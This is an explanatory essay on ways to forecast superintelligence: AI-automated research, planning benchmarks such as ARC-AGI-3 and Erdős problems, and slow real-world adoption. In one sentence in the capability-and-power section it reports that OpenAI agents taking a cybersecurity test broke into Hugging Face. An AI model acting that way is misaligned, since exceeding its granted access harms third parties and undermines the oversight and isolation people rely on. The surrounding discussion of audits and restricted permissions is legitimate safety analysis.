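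An AI that "leads" work doesn't necessarily do all of it by itself. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, only at AL5 would the AI find the problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use by itself. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work. A change in how employees write about their work could explain part of the rise from under 1% to 26%, though probably not most of it.

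It is harder to say how much the rise has sped up progress. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with the 26% if the tasks Claude leads weren't the ones limiting the company's pace.

Anthropic's earlier figures have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, but Anthropic expects the true gain was lower.

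METR, an outside reviewer, distrusts such surveys. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and cited METR's own research showing that the answers tend to be poorly calibrated. METR (2026) would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low if it had only the company's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key area of research.

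Controlled tests show more clearly what the models can do. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code was, so comparisons with earlier models and with people are more informative than the raw figure.

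In a more open-ended test, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an AI safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

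OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This is some way short of the automated AI researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028.

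In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to a researcher's whole job. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two machine-learning papers, which were unpublished so that the agents could not have remembered the answers. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of the test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard to please about their own subject. Still, the test measured whether people who know the question well would accept the finished work, which the companies' figures mostly leave out.

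### Choosing the questions

The most common objection to this marker is that deciding what to study is harder and more important than carrying out the study. Researchers call skill at this "taste". It includes knowing which problems are important, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. If AI lacks taste, even a thousand agents may only run mediocre experiments.

Anthropic accepts that there is a large gap here and that current training methods might not close it. It replies that ideas as important as the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, have so far arrived years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude is now very good at that kind of work.

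The reply is reasonable about the past, but developers were also adding huge amounts of computing power during those years. Small improvements to existing software can run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so it can get at most twice as fast. Similarly, if training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Progress would speed up and then stop unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

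Anthropic also argues that AI would greatly speed up research even if it never acquired taste, because people could spend nearly all their time setting directions. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a job that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If setting directions takes 5% of the work and stays at human speed, research can go at most 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous change but not an explosion, because further improvements in AI could not raise the limit.

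The last part of the reply is that AI may be able to learn taste. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's answer with what the human did. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. However, Anthropic had picked these moments because the human had room to do better. On another 127 moments where the human's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

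The models are therefore getting better at avoiding mistakes that researchers make, but they remain well behind researchers at their best. Choosing the next step of an investigation is also easier than deciding which investigation to begin. AI could make up for weak taste by trying everything only if it had plenty of chips for experiments. Anthropic already has far more new ideas than it can pursue, so it needs somebody to choose well among them.

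### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure the feedback. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities exceeds one. The first is the return to research, which is the same as r. The second is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when its software gets more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

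They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both been roughly tripling each year. They set the third quantity at about 6.5, so the second must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The actual figure seems to be lower than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point. To reach 15%, AI would have to make them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough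 to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

That conclusion could easily be wrong. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Ho that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. With the other numbers unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below even the 9% average.

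The feedback may also be weaker than 9% suggests, because the staff's estimate is probably too high and faster engineers do not speed up the experiments. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would mean a lower return. The calculation is more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for determining which side of the threshold AI is on.

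The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the newest models have improved on general benchmarks without becoming much more useful for research, and the second quantity is smaller than the staff surveys imply. Staff may still be writing code faster, as the surveys suggest.

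Even a strong feedback loop might not lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. An acceleration could be confined to work whose results a computer can check easily, such as software and much of mathematics, while progress in messier fields stayed slow. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence covers virtually all fields, so such an acceleration alone would not meet it. It might still eventually lead to superintelligence if the narrow systems discovered, say, a method of learning from very few examples.

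This may be why forecasters give automation much higher odds than acceleration. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there is a better than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. These forecasts were made nine months apart by different people, but they are compatible, since AI could train its successor without doing so much faster than people can.

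AI could also greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, a possibility METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking. A forecaster who waits for AL5 might then see it only after the acceleration has begun. Watching the lower levels would give her more warning, but the evidence would be harder to interpret. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that new data may not settle the argument, because the two sides begin from different assumptions about how AI research works. If Anthropic's 26% rose to 60%, one side could see the start of an explosion, while the other could reply that Claude was now leading most of the work that had never been the bottleneck.

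## The case for testing AI in unfamiliar environments

AI systems do their best research work in programming and mathematics, where developers have plenty of training data and can check answers automatically. Some researchers think that success in these fields is weak evidence of how close superintelligence is. They would look for a system that quickly learns to act well in an environment unlike anything in its training. Like the planning threshold, this marker requires novelty, but it also requires fast learning.

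### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a fixed task doesn't show how a system would cope with a new one, because a developer can get almost any level of skill by supplying enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard it was to get from the old tasks to the new ones. By this standard, a person who learns a card game in ten minutes and plays it passably has shown more intelligence than a program that plays it perfectly after a million practice games.

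Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests on this principle. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation argues that today's reasoning models can automate work only where the underlying model already contains extensive knowledge of the field and answers can be checked exactly during training. It adds that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of a field in this way. That contrast seems exaggerated, since doctors reason much better about illnesses than about contracts. But people can often work out an unfamiliar situation after very little experience of it, and the foundation wants to know whether AI can too.

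Efficient learning might not be necessary for superintelligence. If developers could train a system on nearly every kind of valuable work, it could outperform people almost everywhere even if it learned slowly. The foundation replies that collecting the knowledge and building the checks needed for this training is expensive, so companies will do it first where the returns are highest. This is a reason to expect delay, but a weaker one if AI takes over building the training environments. Forecasters who think that is likely should be only slightly reassured by an AI that learns slowly.

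The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a related argument about planning. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that considers a sequence of actions, uses a world model to predict where they would lead, scores the predicted result, and adjusts the sequence until the score is good enough. The system then acts, observes what happened and plans again. Using a world model lets the system make its worst mistakes in simulation. The world model has to ignore most details, just as a driver needs to predict what the other cars will do but not how the leaves on the trees will move. LeCun doubts that a model trained to predict text learns to predict the consequences of actions well enough to plan this way. Such a model can write something that reads like a plan without checking where its steps would lead.

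Others point to models' lack of continual learning, which is the ability to keep improving from experience after training ends. In his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each attempt, the teacher sends the student away and writes notes on what went wrong, and the next student has to play from the notes. Patel thinks human employees are valuable largely because they build up context and learn from their failures, and that improving the written instructions can't replace this. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel later that year that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models do not retain what people tell them. He had also found coding models of little help with an unusual program he was writing, because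 they kept trying to make it more typical.

These arguments lead to different tests. Chollet's requires measuring how much experience a system uses in a new environment. LeCun's requires an environment that the system must learn to predict before it can plan, and Patel's requires a job long enough for early lessons to matter later.

### Renaming the blocks

Before testing whether AI can plan somewhere new, a tester needs to know that it is planning rather than recalling plans that other people wrote. PlanBench, a collection of problems that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues developed in 2022 and 2023, includes a simple way to check. Many of its problems come from Blocksworld, in which a planner has to rearrange stacks of lettered blocks. According to *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the planner can pick up, put down, stack and unstack blocks, but it can hold only one at a time and can't take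 a block that has another on top of it. To reach the bottom block of a tower, it has to move every block above it first and remember where each one went.

A language model's training data contains many descriptions of stacking blocks, so the "mystery" version of Blocksworld replaces the names with meaningless ones. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a version in which "on" becomes "pred7" and "stack" becomes "act3". The logic doesn't change, so any plan that solves the original problem also solves the renamed one once translated. Conventional planning software does equally well on both because it never used the meanings of the words. If a language model does much worse on the renamed version, it was probably relying on those meanings.

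Early models did far worse. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that none of the ordinary language models tested solved even 5% of the renamed problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, solved about 98% of the standard problems and 53% of the renamed ones.

Newer models have closed most of the gap, though unevenly. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without help, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, including the mystery blocks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own and needed the researchers' planning method to approach a perfect score. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) applied the same kind of renaming to harder problems from a 2023 planning competition. GPT-4.1 solved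 20 of the standard problems and none of the renamed ones, while GPT-5 solved 205 standard problems and 152 renamed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a modest gap, and some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. But Gemini wrote much more reasoning for the renamed problems, sometimes until it reached its limit, so familiar names still reduce the reasoning it needs, even though it can usually solve the problems without them.

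There is now strong evidence that the best language models do more than recall plans. However, these planning problems come with a complete and correct description of what every action does, and nothing changes unless the planner acts. In LeCun's terms, the tester supplies the world model. Success therefore shows that AI can use a model of an unfamiliar world, but not whether it can build one.

### Games without instructions

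ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, but is not told what any of these do or what counts as winning. The foundation says an agent must explore, build a model that predicts what its actions will cause, work out which outcome to aim for, and plan how to reach it while correcting mistakes.

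Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes completes it, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far. A player who discovers on one level that a switch rotates a bridge may need that fact on the next, together with something new. Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that success requires small amounts of world modelling and continual learning.

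The designers took unusual care to make the games new. They avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of human culture would not help. They considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This is a usable way to decide how different a task must be to count as new, although it compares the games only with one another and not with everything in a model's training data. To rule out luck, the designers ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they never complete a level after the first.

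An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. Thinking does not count as an action. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system built to play the games, describes the penalty for extra actions as quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. If the weights in a six-level game ran from 1 to 6, an agent that matched people on the first two levels and then got stuck would score 3 ÷ 21, or about 14%.

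At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 0.26% for frontier AI and 100% for humans. The human score means that some people solved each game, not that everyone did. After rescoring, the best launch score was about 0.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models may still have understood something about the games, because the scoring formula gives almost no credit for finishing an early level inefficiently. They may also have had trouble perceiving the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then needed an average of 29 steps per level, against 47 for humans. The comparison is crude, as the researchers acknowledge, because it covers only five games, and text probably handicaps people, who are more used to pictures. Still, Gemini could work out the rules from text, so a general inability to do so does not fully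 explain its low score on the original games.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% later that month. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

### What the two harnesses do

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its internal reasoning from earlier turns, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the record gets too long, a process called compaction shortens it. Neither harness contains the rules of the games.

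Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. On the Provider Adapter, which let it remember earlier work, it never scored below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this lowest score is 34 points above the best Standard one. Access to earlier work made far more difference to Astra's score than extra reasoning on each turn.

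Under the formula, an agent could score 62.7% either by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by matching people on many levels and never finishing the rest. ARC Prize had expected AI to solve games inefficiently, but found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra therefore probably lost most of the other 37 points on levels it did not finish. It seems to have had more trouble retaining what it had learned than carrying out plans.

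Which score is fairer depends on what the forecaster wants to learn. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. But it makes a model forget its reasoning after every move and start again from its notes, much as in Patel's saxophone lesson, and no human player has to do that. The Provider Adapter is therefore arguably fairer for comparing AI with people. It is also closer to what customers can use, since companies will sell agents with their memory switched on.

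The choice of harness can easily distort a trend. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web admits that its launch coverage did too. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. Sol had also done much better with its reasoning preserved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first level, but Sol solved all six once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, people also disputed whether the official test of Sol had used an older interface without features that Claude's already had. If it had, the interface accounted for part of the difference between Sol and Opus 5 in July.

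Critics cited in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attribute Astra's records to heavy prompt optimisation. This doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the Provider Adapter very well, because preserving a model's reasoning is a general-purpose feature that gives the model no hints about a particular game. Astra's 62.7% on the plain interface would also have been an extraordinary score six months earlier.

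Several later models have also scored above 97% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*. The table below compares these scores with their scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples.

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
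| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The leaderboard does not list the harness used for each score. GPT-6's entry matches its Provider Adapter result, so the November figures should not be compared with 62.7%. Even so, several models did well on the static puzzles and almost completely failed the games. Acting in an unfamiliar environment evidently requires an ability that inferring a rule from examples does not, though for some models the missing ability may be little more than a good memory for the previous turn.

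### What a perfect score is evidence of

Near the test's launch, Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). A rapid improvement followed within months. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI had arrived.

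The replays are in some ways more informative than the score. Astra took notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in what order. In a separate test that let it run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It began with a program for finding a path, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols, and checked those predictions against what happened on the screen. This looks very much like the loop LeCun described. It is good evidence that systems built on language models can form a world model and plan with it, at least when the world is small and follows exact rules.

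LeCun's harder case is the physical world, which is continuous and often unpredictable, and there is less evidence about how AI performs there. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version and ahead of most AI systems built to control robots. Anthropic says the model's skill extends to tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on, but a simulation is still more predictable than a real kitchen.

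A system could do well on the ARC-AGI-3 games without being a fast learner in general if it had practised on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this kind of practice happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given one of those puzzles as a grid of numbers, it referred to the colours ARC uses for those numbers, although nobody had mentioned ARC or the colours. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to differ from the 25 public ones, but a developer could still generate thousands of similar games and train on them, and outsiders can't check whether any company did. ARC's creator, François Chollet, doesn't count training on millions of games as solving them "the right way".

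The other is a harness that supplies the method of learning. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use the program to plan. In July they reported a score of about 99% on the public games, using unmodified versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and they reran the lower-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score. If the result is roughly right, models released before Astra could already learn these games and come up with new plans when people gave them a strategy for doing so.

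Even an honest perfect score would satisfy only part of the planning threshold. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and nothing happens between turns. Some contain guards or patrols, but these follow set rules and don't learn what the player is trying to do. People can finish most games in a few minutes. Chollet said that the games need the ingredients of human intelligence only "on a very small scale", and this is particularly true of continual learning. An agent that carries a lesson from level two to level five has answered a small version of Patel's objection, but it hasn't shown that it would be better at a job after six months.

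Tests on real work suggest that this difference matters. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models some of its own tasks. All six fell short of the group's standard for an employee, even the two models in the title, whose families had scored 97.72% and 100% on the games. Poor continual learning may not be the cause, since an employee also needs judgement and care. But near-perfect play in unfamiliar games does not guarantee competent office work.

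### New to the system and new to humanity

"Novel" can mean new to the system or new to humanity. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can deal with tasks that are new to it, though an ordinary adult can do them in minutes and solving them adds nothing to human knowledge. A proof of an open mathematical problem is new to humanity, but the system may find it using definitions and techniques it has seen thousands of times. The planning threshold requires only the first kind of novelty.

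An AI system can produce new mathematics and still fail at puzzles that members of the public can solve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on the games, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. The harness turned out to be part of the explanation.

Claims about new mathematics are hard to assess when a company reports only its successes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI acknowledged failing on other major problems but did not disclose how many, or how much human guidance the model received. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoids selective reporting by counting every failure on a fixed list of 68 conjectures. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied all of them, and all were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them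 as the hardest and most interesting of those remaining, and judged that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An AI gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It must write its answer in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems (3%). By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them between them, many in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. The larger number shows that AI can do much more than the fixed-budget test suggested. But OpenAI used a different model and did not follow the test's limits on money and time, so the two figures can't be used to measure how fast AI improved between September and October.

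When AI produces new mathematics, it shows some of the abilities needed to make new plans in the world. A new proof is a long chain of dependent steps that the AI could not have copied, and an agent working for up to three days has to divide the problem up and abandon approaches that fail. AI can also combine ideas from distant fields. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a method from a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and other researchers soon used related techniques on other important problems.

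But mathematics also meets both of the foundation's conditions for easy automation: the models know the field well, and software can check the result exactly. Someone else has already chosen the goal, and the rules never change. A failed attempt uses some computing time but leaves the problem unchanged, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and needs only one to work. Carlsmith valued planning most where there is little room for trial and error. A company entering a new market may get only one attempt, its competitors will watch and respond, and no program can verify its plan beforehand.

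A forecaster should therefore treat the proofs as fairly weak evidence about planning in the world, because AI could plausibly get very good at mathematics without getting much better at dealing with people. The proofs are stronger evidence that AI can automate research, much of which also consists of trying many ideas and checking which ones work. The games, by contrast, test whether an agent can work out what to do without instructions, but their levels are so small that one good idea about the rules is often enough to finish them.

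## The case for watching effects in the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, don't think any ability shown in a laboratory will mark the point at which AI transforms the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because people have to build products from new abilities, adopt them and reorganise their work around them. A forecaster who agrees will pay less attention to test scores and more to what people outside the AI companies do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor still consider AI important, as Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, and they put it on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

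### From ability to effect

A month later, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AGI is not a milestone* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil (since renamed AI as Normal Technology). It contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and the bomb changed world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to disagree about whether a given system counts as AGI, and they expect the economy to look much the same the week after its release.

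AI as Normal Technology divides the path from AI's abilities to their effects in the world into four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws, which is the slowest. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric power, left everything else in place, and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, which let them lay out factories around the assembly line and change how they hired and trained workers. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July conference talk, Narayanan says the equivalent change has not really started for AI, even in software engineering.

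Unreliability slows the earlier stages. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected.

An average score can also hide how an agent fails. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, in which case somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's group therefore measured consistency, robustness to small changes in the environment, the agent's ability to tell whether it had succeeded, and how much damage its failures did. Across about two years of models from three leading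 companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The July talk predates GPT-6 Astra and the other models released that autumn.

This matters for the planning threshold because few companies would let an agent run a business if it formed a brilliant new plan only one time in three, even though such an agent might impress a tester.

### Capability and power

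Narayanan and Kapoor also think that discussions of AGI confuse capability with power. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, which is a property of the AI system, and power as the ability to modify the environment, which depends on what people allow the system to do. Their example is the description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and directing experiments, which require somebody to give the system a budget and some authority. However capable an AI is, it can't do the whole job of a medical researcher if society won't let it experiment on patients.

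On this account, AI has to gain power before people can lose control of it. AI Snake Oil argues that people can prevent this by keeping AI under human oversight, whatever its capabilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests methods from other kinds of engineering, such as audits, restricted permissions and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit, and argues that companies have commercial reasons to use them. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo, which was cautious, did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

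The distinction explains why a laboratory test can't establish how dangerous an AI would be once deployed, as with the "strategically superhuman" agent. But it is less reassuring when the capability is itself a means of getting power. Skill at hacking, for example, gives an AI access that nobody granted. In July 2026, according to METR, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better isolation might well have stopped them, but more capable agents require better isolation, so capability still matters even if people are careful about granting power.

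Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. They think human abilities come mostly from learning and tools, including AI, so AI acting alone should be compared with people using AI. That standard rises as AI improves. Genewein and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting their human experts to 2010 technology. This makes superintelligence easier to define, but an AI could pass their test and still be no better than people with up-to-date AI tools.

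### Erdil's bottlenecks

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, reached similar timelines by different reasoning. In 2025 his median estimate was that remote work, meaning jobs people can do from home, would be fully automated in about 20 years. He gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks explosive economic growth is quite plausible eventually, but he expects AI to automate much of the economy first.

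He disagrees with people who have short timelines mainly about whether AI could speed up its own development through software alone. He thinks a researcher's job is messier than writing code and interpreting results, so automating it shouldn't be much easier than automating other remote work. He also expects AI researchers to run short of real-world data and computing power for experiments.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay illustrates the data problem by comparing AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, mastered chess after only a few hours of play against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving lets them collect better data, but the process took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Companies also have a lot of unwritten knowledge, which an AI may have to learn separately at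 each one.

Erdil admits that these arguments are "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, within the following decade, algorithmic progress will run ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubles. That would be clear evidence that he was wrong about the bottlenecks.

Erdil also expects AI workers to need, at first, at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers they replace. His evidence is that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at agentic work such as online research. He explains this pattern by Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks which evolution has made easy for people are hard for computers. (Narayanan calls the paradox "neither true nor useful" in an essay listed in his and Kapoor's *At a glance*.)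 On Erdil's rough estimate of 10^15 operations a second per brain, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about four million people. If prices keep falling at the current rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. Nobody knows whether AI will use that power more or less efficiently than people do, so this equivalence is only a plausible default.

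He got a shorter estimate from revenue. The world's remote workers earn perhaps $20 trillion a year, and Nvidia's sales would reach that amount in seven or eight years if they kept growing at their long-run exponential rate. He expected slower growth because sales had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2023, adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. Growth hasn't slowed yet. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year, an average gain of about $50 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. If revenue kept growing by 106% a year, it would reach $20 trillion in under six years.

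This weakens Erdil's case for a slowdown, though six more years of doubling would be extraordinary. Nvidia's sales also measure what companies spend on AI, and could keep rising for some time even if AI did very little useful work.

### What the figures show

Narayanan and Kapoor would measure how many people use AI, for how long and for what. Many people can have access to AI but use it little. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, as the study's figures imply, it raises overall productivity by less than 1%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after the models were released.

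The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August. If the share kept rising by half a point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031. But a firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot and a firm that has rebuilt its whole business around AI would both answer yes, so most of the slow adaptation that Narayanan describes could happen without changing a firm's answer.

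McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings was 37%, roughly the same as the year before. This fits the normal-technology view well, but the earnings question doesn't measure whether the benefit is growing at companies that already had one. Competition can also pass savings on to customers, who would then benefit from AI without profits rising.

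Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study of programmers is more informative because it follows the work to the finished product. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

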